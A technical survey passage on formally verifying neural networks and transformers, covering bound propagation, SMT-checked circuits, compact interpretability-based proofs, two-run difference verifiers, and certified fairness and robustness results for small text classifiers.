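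By the earlier extrapolation from BuFFeT's baseline, one bound would take about 35 minutes at 34 layers, before allowing for the greater width of the model in the running example. An accelerator could run more than 260,000 prompts in that time, which is between $5^7$ and $5^8$, so computing a bound saves time only if at least eight words are still undecided. With twenty words, if the bounds began to succeed only when eight words remained, the verifier would need $5^{12}$ bounds, which would take about 16,000 years. If they succeeded with fifteen words remaining, it would need 3,125 bounds, which would take 76 days.

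Splitting on an internal unit fixes the sign of a ReLU's input or halves the range of a score. Each split creates only two cases, and the verifier can target the unit that contributes most to the looseness. But each split directly tightens the bounds on only one unit, and the running example has nearly 22 million attention scores alone. The prompts in each case also no longer form a simple set of word lists, so the verifier must carry the new condition through its other bounds. A case may even contain no real prompt, and the verifier must still rule it out. With ReLUs, splitting ends once the verifier has fixed every sign. With exponentials and products, the verifier can keep halving ranges forever, and the search may never finish if the smallest margin is exactly zero. Token splits suit short lists of words because they have a known end point, while internal splits suit continuous regions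 with many coordinates.

### Models built for a solver

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers take a logical formula about numbers and either find values that satisfy it or prove that none exist. To verify a property of a network, a program encodes the network and the negation of the property as one formula. If the solver proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, the property holds. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) redesigns transformers so that they can be verified this way. One property it checks is two-run invariance over a finite set of prompts, with the answer restricted to two candidate tokens.

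The smaller model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It has two tasks, choosing the quotation mark or the bracket that matches an earlier opening one, and each task has 128 possible inputs. Somani used sparsemax along with a variant of ReLU and a piecewise-linear normalization. He verified *circuits*, which keep the few connections a task needs and set all others to zero. The circuits for both tasks satisfied invariance and three other properties, one of which is that small changes to the final internal vector do not alter the decision.

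That result depended on the training run. When Somani retrained the same design, the solver could not settle this last property for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, although it found no wrong decision. The perturbed values could cross from one linear piece of the normalization to another, which the proof method did not cover. Removing the normalization solved the problem and reduced the encoding from about 113,000 logical assertions per connection to about 66,000.

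At the scale of GPT-2, direct encodings stayed intractable, because attention at a width of 768 creates too many products of variables. Somani therefore changed the model further:

- He removed all 25 normalization steps, which raised the language-modelling loss by 0.0087. Sparsemax and the ReLU variant had already added 0.063 to the loss of an ordinary model, 3.134.
- He replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that select positions by token and location, so that no products of queries and keys remained in the circuit.
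- He retrained only those two heads' value and output matrices and froze every other parameter.

The final circuit for quotation marks uses one of the two heads and has three connections. Somani verified it on 1,280 listed prompts in 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding that kept all intermediate values symbolic took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt. At that rate, building it for the whole list would take more than a week.

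The gain comes from fixing the prompt, which makes the program's selection constant, gives every ReLU a known sign, and reduces the circuit to exact fractions that the verifier only has to compare. For invariance, this is enumeration in exact arithmetic, and Somani acknowledges that enumeration is enough to compare decisions on 1,280 prompts. The solver adds guarantees over continuous changes to the final vector, which enumeration could not provide.

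The proof covers the circuit, while an ordinary user would run the full model. Somani tested the modified full model only by running it, and it also answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. A proof about a small circuit could miss an input on which the circuit and the full model differ. In his earlier attempts to extract circuits without replacing the model's attention, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on all but one of 512 new prompts. For brackets, the only circuit that passed such a test retained all 144 attention heads.

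### Proofs that use what the model has learned

Another way to shorten a proof is to find out how the trained weights solve the task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with one attention head, 32-entry vectors, and no feed-forward part or normalization. They average 99.92% accuracy over all $64^4\approx16.8$ million sequences. The proofs give a lower bound on that accuracy.

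A brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. A shorter proof relies on the head outputting a weighted average, which means the worst sequences are the ones where the numbers other than the largest and the last are as uniform as possible. The model is right on a mixed sequence if it is right on every sequence that uses only the mixed sequence's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other values. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases to check.

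Even shorter proofs depend on what the particular models learned. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence, and copies the number it attends to. The matrix that determines attention between tokens therefore has one dominant component, about 620 times as large as the next. A proof can keep that component, bound the worst-case effect of the rest, and treat all numbers well below the maximum together.

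| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | $1.4\times10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplified matrices for attention and the direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with standard error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

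The second proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 loses 25 points. Regrouping terms matters because short proofs minimize parts of the calculation separately. Suppose one part equals $y$ and another equals $-y$ plus a small remainder, with $y$ between 0 and 10. Their sum is always small, but their separate minimums add up to about −10. Moving the average of the second part into the first lets the two cancel.

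Deeper simplification leads to the same accumulation of errors as layer-by-layer bounds. Gross and colleagues could simplify the combined attention matrix with little error. When they instead simplified the matrices that multiply together to form it, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up in practice.

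An accuracy bound can also imply a bound on invariance. Swapping the first two numbers does not change the maximum, so the model must give the same answer before and after the swap if the proof covers both sequences. The proof covers 95.31% of sequences, so at least 90.6% belong to a pair in which both sequences are covered. A certificate of invariance would have to cover every pair. The method also requires a known correct answer for each input, which a task such as triage may not have.

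Researchers had to work out each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate the process with a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes the values in all layers of a model by one shared list of features. It also reports that, in a study by Wu and colleagues (2025), a more detailed account of how a network performs group operations gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. In the crosscoder proof, the error bound $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ has the form

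$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $e_l$ the new error from describing the layer by its features. The constants again multiply from layer to layer, so the final bound can be very large even if every $e_l$ is small.

The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bounds are useful for a single feed-forward layer but uninformative for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit. On average, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total at a unit. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap raised that share to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's values by about 20%. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs are still limited to small models, as is a related approach that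 uses neural-network verifiers to find circuits guaranteed to agree with the model over a continuous region.

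## Verifying two copies of the network together

An anchored property needs only one copy of the network, and so do some open-pair properties, but others can require two. Suppose the model in the running example recommends urgent care for every wording. One single-copy proof can show that all the "he" prompts get that answer, and another can show the same for the "she" prompts. The second copy matters when the answer varies with the wording.

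### From programs to networks

Software verification researchers met this problem first. A login page, for example, should respond to a visitor the same way regardless of other people's passwords. Showing a violation takes two runs with the same request but different stored passwords, because a single run does not reveal how the page would have responded with other passwords. This makes the requirement a 2-safety property.

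*Self-composition* turns a property of two runs into a property of one program. The verifier copies the program, renames the copy's variables so the two don't interfere, runs one after the other, and checks that the outputs match. Any tool for verifying single programs can then do this check.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, describe the neural equivalent, a *product network*. If a layer computes $Wx+b$, the corresponding layer of the product network computes

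$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\x'\end{pmatrix}\;\mapsto\;\begin{pmatrix}W&0\\0&W\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\x'\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}b\\b\end{pmatrix}.$$

ReLU acts on each entry as before, and a final step compares the two outputs. The permitted relation between $x$ and $x'$ becomes a constraint on the joint input. In the running example, the two halves of that input have the same wording but different attribute values. Each half of a product transformer would attend only to its own 200 positions. Both halves use the same weights, so a verifier needs to store them only once.

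### Three costs of doubling

One pass of bound propagation takes about twice as long with two copies, so the 35 minutes extrapolated earlier for a 34-layer model would become about 70. The causal mask reduces this a little, because the pass can skip the second copy's positions before the attribute word, even if synonyms vary there.

The slowdown can be much larger for exact splitting. A network with 30 ReLUs of undecided sign has up to $2^{30}$ cases, about a billion. Its product network has 60 undecided ReLUs and up to $2^{60}$ cases. At a million cases per second, checking every case would take about 18 minutes for the single network and 37,000 years for the product network. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes the same growth for mixed-integer programs. Encoding $k$ runs of a network with $n$ ReLUs can take $kn$ integer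 variables, and solving time grows exponentially with that number.

The squared number of cases is only an upper limit. Two similar inputs put most ReLUs on the same side of zero in both copies, so most combinations of signs never occur, although a solver still has to rule them out. Splitting on words avoids the squaring because fixing a word narrows the ranges in both copies at once. Twenty words with five wordings each still give at most $5^{20}$ cases. The complexity class also stays the same. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same output class is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of a single network.

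The third drawback is lost precision, which appears even in a one-line function. Let $f(x)=3x$, with $x$ and $x'$ both between 0 and 10 and at most 0.1 apart. Each output lies between 0 and 30, so subtracting the two ranges only shows that the outputs differ by at most 30. Tracking the difference directly gives the exact bound, $3\times0.1=0.3$.

Linear bounds would also give 0.3 here, because they keep the inputs as variables and can use the constraint that links them. They become loose once there is a ReLU. Let $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-15)$, and let $z$ and $z'$ be the ReLU's inputs in the two copies, both between −15 and 15. The upper line for the first copy is $(z+15)/2$, and the best lower line for the second is $z'/2$. Subtracting them gives a bound of $7.5+0.15=7.65$, although the true difference never exceeds 0.3.

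| How the verifier bounds the two copies | Largest difference allowed for $3x$ | Largest difference allowed for $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-15)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 30 | 15 |
| Linear bounds, linked only at the input | 0.3 | 7.65 |
| Difference tracked at every step | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 7.5 comes from approximating the ReLU independently in each copy, so it remains even if the two inputs are equal. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two copies of a tiny network that receive the same input. Each copy's zonotope gets its own error term for the one undecided ReLU. Subtracting one zonotope from the other leaves both error terms, so the computed difference ranges from −1 to 1. If the difference is tracked directly instead, it stays at zero.

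### Difference bounds

A difference bound encloses $\Delta$, the value of a unit in one run minus its value in the other. A linear layer turns $\Delta$ into $W\Delta$, and the constant $b$ cancels. A ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart or reverses their order, so the difference $\Delta y$ after it lies between zero and the difference $\Delta x$ before it. If $\Delta x$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the tightest straight lines around all such pairs are

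$$\frac{l\,(u-\Delta x)}{u-l}\;\le\;\Delta y\;\le\;\frac{u\,(\Delta x-l)}{u-l}.$$

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier RaVeN uses these lines. RaVeN also keeps the ordinary ranges for each run, because they can tighten the bounds on the difference. For example, if a ReLU's input is negative in both runs, both outputs are zero, however far apart the inputs were.

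*Differential zonotopes* apply the same idea to zonotopes. The verifier propagates three of them together, one for each run and one for the difference, with shared unknowns. Teuber and colleagues built the first tool of this kind, VeryDiff, to compare two networks on the same input, such as an original network and a smaller version with some weights removed. They tested whether the two networks' scores always stay within a set tolerance. For collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff certified 150 cases, compared with 121 for the general verifier α,β-CROWN. For networks that read handwritten digits, the counts were 352 and 175. With the difference zonotope turned off, VeryDiff certified only about one fifteenth as many digit cases.

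TwoSafe, the tool from Athavale and colleagues, adapts the method to one network and two inputs, which is the setting of two-run invariance. The main difficulty is encoding the input pairs. Take one coordinate between 0 and 1, with the two inputs at most 0.1 apart. Using the same unknown for both inputs would force them to be equal, which is unsound. Using separate unknowns would allow them to be 1 apart, which is far too loose. TwoSafe gives them one large shared term and a small separate term each:

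$$x=0.5+0.45\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\varepsilon_2,\qquad x'=0.5+0.45\,\varepsilon_1+0.05\,\varepsilon_3,$$

with every $\varepsilon_i$ between −1 and 1. This covers exactly the permitted pairs. Splitting also needs care, because cutting the range at 0.5 for both inputs would leave out pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52. TwoSafe halves the range of one $\varepsilon_i$ instead, which produces slightly overlapping cases and leaves no pair out.

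The verifier RACoon, by Banerjee and Singh, calculates how many images in a group the network must still classify correctly when the same small disturbance $d$ is applied to all of them. It links the runs by deriving an adjustable linear bound on each image's margin and tuning the bounds together, rather than by tracking differences unit by unit. Suppose the bounds for two images are $0.2+d$ and $0.2-d$, with $d$ between −1 and 1. Each can fall to −0.8, but their average is always 0.2, so no single disturbance makes both margins negative.

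Banerjee and Singh tested this on 14 combinations of convolutional network and disturbance size, each with ten random groups of images. Each group contained 20 handwritten digits or 10 small colour photographs from CIFAR10. Compared with treating the images separately, linking the runs only at the input raised guaranteed accuracy by at most five percentage points in all but one combination. Tuning the bounds together added another 5 to 16.5 points for digits and 3 to 22 for photographs, and took at most 12 seconds per group. The runs therefore have to stay linked inside the network, as they did in the ReLU example.

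### Splitting on the difference

The lines for $\Delta y$ leave slack. If $\Delta x$ ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, they allow the outputs to differ by 0.15 even when the inputs are equal. SABRE, the verifier from Fukuda and colleagues, removes this slack by treating $\Delta x\le0$ and $\Delta x\ge0$ as separate cases. In each case, the possible pairs of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ form a triangle that straight lines describe exactly. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. It is incomplete because the sign of a ReLU's input can remain undecided even after the sign of the difference is known.

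The SABRE evaluation covered 817 problems. Each problem was to determine whether one chosen output can change by more than a tolerance between two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart. SABRE starts by running RaVeN, so the table counts only the problems that each kind of splitting solved beyond those RaVeN solved. The last column gives the better result of two methods that split on the sign of a single ReLU's input in one copy of the network.

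| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting differences | Added by splitting single ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits (MNIST), fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits (MNIST), convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
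| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%, within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. The problems on digits and photographs covered only pairs in which both images were within at most 12/256 of the brightness scale from a sample image.

On the photographs, splitting differences did worse than splitting single ReLUs at $\varepsilon=1/256$, where it added 5 problems and the other methods added 16 each. It did better at $\varepsilon=3/256$, where it added 8 and they added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting a difference achieves little when its range is already narrow, and that the many undecided ReLUs in this network reduce the benefit of each split.

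### Close scores and equal answers

These gains mostly concern scores, and a bound on score differences does not always prove two-run invariance, which requires the answers to match. For a model with two possible answers, let $m$ be the margin of the first answer in one run and $m'$ its margin in the other, and suppose the two are known to differ by at most 0.3. If $m=2$, then $m'$ is at least 1.7 and the answers match. If $m=0.1$, then $m'$ could be −0.2, so the answers might differ. Invariance requires the answers to match in every case, including those where $m$ is barely positive, and there the difference bound helps only if it is close to zero.

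Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences slowed VeryDiff down when the property to verify was that two networks always choose the same class. They argue that this problem affects difference tracking in general, not just when it uses zonotopes.

Restricting inputs to word lists does not automatically prevent disagreement near a decision boundary. Suppose the "he" prompt gets answer A with one wording and answer B with another. Somewhere on the line between the two sets of embeddings, the "he" margin crosses zero. Unless the "she" margin crosses zero at the same point, the two runs disagree somewhere nearby. No word produces the point where they disagree, but it lies inside the convex hull, so the property is false for the hull even if it holds for every listed prompt. A sound method that treats the whole hull as one case therefore cannot certify the property. The verifier has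 to split on words until the answer is constant within each case. Single-copy proofs for "he" and "she" would then also work, although a difference bound may still be a quicker way to obtain the second proof.

### Restricting the property to confident answers

Difference bounds become useful again if the property excludes answers with small margins. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) do this by setting a confidence threshold $\tau$ for one of the two answers. Their weaker version requires agreement only if both answers exceed $\tau$. An image that gets "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a small change, "cat" with 60% violates the first version at $\tau=0.8$ but not the second. They consider the weaker version reasonable when a person reviews all low-confidence answers.

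Confidence comes from a softmax over the final scores, so the verifier needs a linear condition to replace it. If the top answer has probability at least $\tau$, every rival has at most $1-\tau$. The ratio of the two is at least $\tau/(1-\tau)$, and so

$$z_{\text{top}}-z_j\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\qquad\text{for every rival } j .$$

For $\tau=0.9$, the required lead is 2.2, so a bound of 0.3 on the difference in margins is more than enough to prove agreement. Teuber and colleagues derived this condition, which replaces a 35-segment approximation in the 2024 method.

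With two classes the condition is exact. With more, it also admits some answers below the confidence threshold, because several classes can each trail the top one by just the required amount. For five classes and $\tau=0.9$, it admits answers with a confidence as low as 69%. The method is still sound, but it has to prove more than the property requires. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the condition would admit top tokens with a probability as low as 0.007%, as long as their logits exceeded every other token's by 2.2.

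The threshold greatly affected VeryDiff's performance. On networks that classify particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff certified in 77 cases that the smaller version of a network gives the same answer as the original whenever the original is confident, compared with 18 cases for α,β-CROWN. At $\tau=0.99$, VeryDiff ran up to 677 times faster when it tracked differences than when it did not.

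Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks with various thresholds and input distances of 0.001 to 0.1, and allowed two hours per setting.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | Settings tested | Proved if one answer is confident | Proved if both are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifying particles | 16 | 80 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
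| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Recognizing physical activity | 561 | 500 | 10 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 tool, which had previously handled at most 15 ReLUs, completed proofs only in the two bar exam settings. In the others it ran out of time or memory, or produced false counterexamples. Higher thresholds made TwoSafe's proofs faster by excluding more inputs. For the collision-avoidance network, the one-confident-answer version took almost two hours at $\tau=0.7$ and three minutes at $\tau=0.99$. The physical-activity network has the most ReLUs, but most of its successful proofs took only seconds, perhaps partly because its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

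TwoSafe may have to solve a linear program for every ordered pair of different classes. That is up to 20 programs for five classes, but about 16 billion for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so this step is better suited to choosing from a short list of answers than to cases when any token can come next.

In the triage example, a restricted certificate would leave out the patients whose recommendation is a close call. With the version that requires only one confident answer, a confident answer to the prompt as received guarantees the same answer to the swapped prompt without another run. But with only two attribute values, running the swapped prompt takes 8 milliseconds and checks that patient directly, whatever the confidence. The certificate is therefore mainly useful when someone needs the guarantee before deployment or when each prompt has too many variants to run.

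### What attention would require

The developers of SABRE, TwoSafe, VeryDiff and RACoon tested them on feed-forward and convolutional ReLU networks, which have no attention. A difference-tracking verifier for transformers would need rules for products and softmax as well. For a query $q$ and key $k$ in one run and $q'$ and $k'$ in the other, with $\Delta q=q'-q$ and $\Delta k=k'-k$, adding and subtracting $q'\cdot k$ gives

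$$q'\cdot k'-q\cdot k=\Delta q\cdot k+q'\cdot\Delta k .$$

If a head's queries and keys each have 128 entries between −1 and 1, and each entry differs by at most 0.01 between the runs, subtracting separate ranges gives a bound of 23 on the change in the attention score, while the identity gives 0.23. The identity's bound grows with the possible size of $k$ and $q'$. If the bounds on their entries have widened to ±10, the same differences give a bound of 2.3.

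The next step is softmax. If the scores change by $\Delta s_j$, the new weights are

$$w'_j=\frac{w_j\,e^{\Delta s_j}}{\sum_l w_l\,e^{\Delta s_l}} .$$

When every $\Delta s_j$ lies between $a$ and $b$, no weight can grow or shrink by more than a factor of $e^{b-a}$. Like the softmax Lipschitz bound given earlier, this depends only on how far apart the score changes are. Changes of ±0.23 give a factor of 1.6, and changes of ±2.3 give about 90. The head's output then changes by

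$$\sum_j w'_j v'_j-\sum_j w_j v_j=\sum_j \Delta w_j\,v_j+\sum_j w'_j\,\Delta v_j .$$

The changes in the attention weights add up to zero, so a verifier can subtract the same vector from every $v_j$ in the first sum. The bound then depends on how much the values differ from each other, not on how large they are. The same product rule covers the gated feed-forward part, and also RMSNorm if the verifier treats it as multiplication by $1/r(x)$.

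An attribute swap changes only one row of the 200-row input table. The change is much larger than the distances in the tests above, but it is known exactly because it is the difference between two fixed embeddings. Linear layers carry a known difference forward without losing precision.

In the first layer, a later position has the same query in both runs, and only the attribute's key and value differ. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the weights that this position gives to the attribute word, $v$ the attribute's value in the first run, $\Delta v$ its change, and $\bar v$ the weighted average of all the other values. The other weights keep their proportions, so $\bar v$ is the same in both runs, and the output changes by

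$$w'\,\Delta v+(w'-w)(v-\bar v).$$

If the attribute word receives 1% of the attention and the swap raises its score by 1, its weight becomes 2.7%. The later position then receives only 2.7% of the change in value, plus 1.7% of the gap between $v$ and $\bar v$, so a large difference at the attribute's position becomes a small one at the later position. The residual sum at the attribute's own position still carries the full difference to the next layer.

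A single layer spreads the difference to every position after the attribute word. In the first layer, the swap can change only 200 of the 20,100 attention scores in each head. In the second layer, it can change 19,910 of them if the attribute is the 20th token. From then on, queries, keys and values can all differ at once, and their exact differences depend on the wording of the rest of the prompt.

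The verifier therefore has to multiply each difference by ranges that hold for all the wordings. In the running example, those ranges widen from layer to layer for the same reasons that single-copy proofs fail, and the difference bounds widen with them. Tracking differences prevents the second copy from adding a large error, but it cannot make up for loose bounds on the first. If the wording is fixed, the ranges shrink to single values, and two ordinary runs give the exact difference. The method would help most when the context varies too much to enumerate but little enough that the single-run bounds stay tight through all 34 layers.

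## The largest models certified by sound bounds or exhaustive checks

Researchers have used sound bounds to prove anchored properties of whole transformers far smaller than current language models. They have also checked language models with up to 7 billion parameters by running them on every prompt in a small set. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* for models that choose an agent's next action in simple games.

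The table lists the main results, including some from earlier sections. Width is the number of entries in each token's vector.

| Result | Layers | Width | Parameters | Input length | What may vary | Certified | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, film reviews | 3 | 256 | 1.6 million plus embeddings | Up to 32 tokens | One word's vector, in a ball | Average radius 0.17 | |
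| Zhang and colleagues, film reviews | 1 | | | | Two duplicated words and two synonyms | 64.8% of test sentences | |
| Chen and colleagues, salaries | 8 | 8 | 250,000 | 20 tokens | Every word's vector, in a box; 51 choices per gendered word | 20 of 20 sentences | |
| Chen and colleagues, salaries | 10 | 8 | 250,000 | 20 tokens | The same | 4 of 20 sentences | |
| Chen and colleagues, toxic comments | 3 | 8 | 250,000 | 20 tokens | Every word's vector, in a box; 51 choices per toxic word | 15 of 20 sentences | |
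| Liu and colleagues, film reviews | 6 | 512 | | | One word's vector, in a ball | A radius for each task | 974 seconds, two graphics processors |
| Somani, quotation marks | One head | 768 | | | 1,280 listed prompts | All, for a circuit | 67 seconds |
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, Llama 3.2 | | | 3 billion | | 691 game states | All | 678 seconds, AMD Ryzen 7 |
| Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, Mistral | | | 7 billion | | 48 game states | All | 8 seconds, AMD Ryzen 7 |

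### The first transformer certificates

Shi and colleagues tested classifiers with one to three layers on film reviews (SST) and business reviews (Yelp). They varied the vector of one word within a ball and computed the largest radius at which they could prove the label stayed the same. To measure how loose their bounds were, they replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label, which no certified radius can exceed.

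The table gives straight-line distances, averaged over ten test sentences and over the choice of word.

| Layers | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest word that changes the label | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

As depth increased, the certified radius fell by 62% on SST and 85% on Yelp, but the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed. Most of the fall therefore comes from looser bounds rather than more sensitive models. With three layers on SST, interval bounds certified a radius about 260 million times smaller than the one in the table.

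The certified radius fell by about half when two words could vary. Shi and colleagues used shorter sentences for this test, and they did not search for harmful pairs of words because there were too many combinations to try.

They compared running times on models a quarter as wide, using an NVIDIA TITAN X graphics processor. Their method took about 25 seconds, while a fully backward method took 140 to 180 seconds and certified nearly the same radii. They left out BERT because the methods of the time could not bound it tightly.

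The certified radii also partly reflected the words' meanings. In 100 SST sentences, the word with the smallest radius was on average 0.57 from neutral on a sentiment scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.01 for the word with the largest radius.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to zonotopes. According to Chen and colleagues, this made it possible to verify longer sentences in which every word varies at once.

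### A certificate for swapped gender words

The certificate from Chen and colleagues comes closest to covering a swapped user attribute. Their model reads a sentence about a person and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. They generated the sentences from 1994 US census records, using a template with phrases such as "sex is female" and "relationship is Husband". The 8-layer and 10-layer versions were each right on 88% of test sentences.

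Chen and colleagues trained the word vectors first, pulling gendered words together and pushing unrelated words apart, then kept the vectors fixed while training the rest of the model. "Male" and "female" are 0.0003 apart in the coordinate where they differ most. Coordinates run from about −1.7 to 1.7, so the two words differ by less than a ten-thousandth of the range.

To verify a sentence, the method put a box of half-width $\epsilon$ around each word's vector and passed the boxes through the network as a zonotope. A binary search found the largest $\epsilon$ at which the label provably stayed the same. A sentence counted as certified if this $\epsilon$ was at least 0.0003, because the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female" all lie within that distance.

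The 8-layer model passed on all 20 sentences, with half-widths from 0.0004 to 0.0011. Chen and colleagues picked these sentences at random from the training data, ten from each income class. Each has 20 tokens, fewer than the full template sentence. The result is an anchored property of these 20 records, whereas an open-pair property would have to cover every record that fits the template.

Some natural swaps fall outside the boxes. "Husband" and "wife" are 0.0006 apart, which is more than the certified half-width for three of the 20 sentences. If one of those sentences contains "husband", the certificate does not cover changing the person's sex and also replacing "husband" with "wife". Ordinary synonyms such as "big" and "large" are even farther apart, at 0.0027, more than twice the largest certified half-width. The 50 neighbours of "female" include "deer", "lion" and "womb", so the certificate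 also covers some replacements of no practical interest.

The share of sentences certified also depends on how many neighbours the test includes. With 150 neighbours, the required half-width rises to 0.0006, and 17 of the 20 sentences would pass. With 200, it rises to 0.02, and none would pass.

### What enumeration would cost here

A computer could run the model on all these gendered substitutions. A sentence with one gendered word has 51 versions, the original and one for each of the word's 50 neighbours, so 20 sentences take 1,020 runs. If each sentence had two such words, it would have 2,601 versions, and the 20 sentences would take 52,020 runs.

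Nearly all of the model's 250,000 parameters are word vectors. Its eight layers contain only a few thousand weights, so an ordinary processor doing 10 billion operations per second could finish the 52,020 runs in a second or two. Even the 8-billion-parameter model in the running example would need about seven minutes on one accelerator. Chen and colleagues' figure of $10^{90}$ inputs counts all strings of 20 tokens, not these substitutions.

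Enumeration would also give an exact answer for each sentence without specially trained word vectors. When Chen and colleagues skipped that training, the vectors for "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and none of the 20 sentences passed.

The region-based certificate becomes more useful as the number of gendered words grows. Five such words give 345 million versions of a sentence, which the 8-billion-parameter model would take 32 days to run. The zonotope computation takes the same time however many words are gendered. It also covers gendered words missing from the list if their vectors lie inside the box.

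This approach works here because the model receives almost no information about which gendered word the sentence contains. Blindness hides the words completely, so it requires no analysis of the network.

### Two more layers, and another task

With 10 layers, only 4 of the 20 sentences passed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the deeper model is less fair, but they also point out that their method can fail to certify a fair model, and the two extra layers may have made the bounds too loose. Running the model on 51 versions of each of the 16 remaining sentences (816 runs) would show whether any of these substitutions changes the answer. Depth may not be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues trained the two models with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

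The same method certified 15 of 20 sentences, at the required half-width of 0.0045, for a three-layer model that detects toxic comments with 91% accuracy. The goal was to ensure that someone could not evade the filter by respelling an insult. But the 50 nearest neighbours of one insult include a semicolon, several word fragments and the padding token that fills up short inputs. A toxic sentence containing that insult can therefore be certified only if the filter still labels it toxic when a semicolon replaces the insult.

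### Training a larger model for robustness

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, train BERT-base with a penalty on the sensitivity of its attention layers and report certified radii for it. BERT-base has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, and would be a much larger certified network.

Let $A_{ij}$ be an upper limit on how fast output $i$ of an attention layer can change with input $j$, anywhere in the allowed region. If the input changes by $\delta$, the output changes by at most

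$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .$$

The penalty is the sum of all these limits, and it discourages the model from learning attention patterns that react strongly to small changes.

Training with the penalty made the model much more resistant to attacks. On IMDB film reviews, a program called BERT-Attack searched for word substitutions that would mislead the model. Under this attack, an ordinary BERT was right on 5.8% of reviews, while the model trained with the penalty was right on 72.9%. Both were right on about 92% of unchanged reviews. Each pass through the training data took 4.52 minutes with the penalty and 4.48 minutes without it.

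Bouri and colleagues then calculate a radius for each text by dividing the margin by a limit on how fast the winning score can change. They report that 99.4% of predictions on IMDB cannot change within a radius of 0.1, and 93.8% within a radius of 1. The first figure can exceed the model's accuracy because it includes stable predictions that are wrong.

These radii are not sound certificates for BERT, for several reasons:

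- The proof limits how far the winning score can fall, but a rival's score can rise at the same time. If the margin is 1, a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 0.6 together change the answer.
- The formula uses the gradient of the winning score at the original text. The proof needs a limit on that gradient throughout the region, where it may be larger.
- The proof treats the final scores as a function of a single attention layer's output. BERT has 12 such layers, and its residual sums also carry the input around them.
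- In the experiments, Bouri and colleagues approximated the sensitivity term. For 200 tokens, the full set of limits would have about 2 billion entries for one head and 283 billion for all 144. Computing them all in every training step would take far more than the 1% of extra time that they report.

Even valid radii of this size would not cover many word substitutions. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, Bouri and colleagues report that 89.4% of predictions are stable within a radius of 1. Another attack, TextBugger, cut accuracy on the same task from 90.7% to 42.3%. If both results are right, the model's answer is stable within that radius for more than a third of the texts but still changes under attack, because the attack moves those texts farther than the radius.

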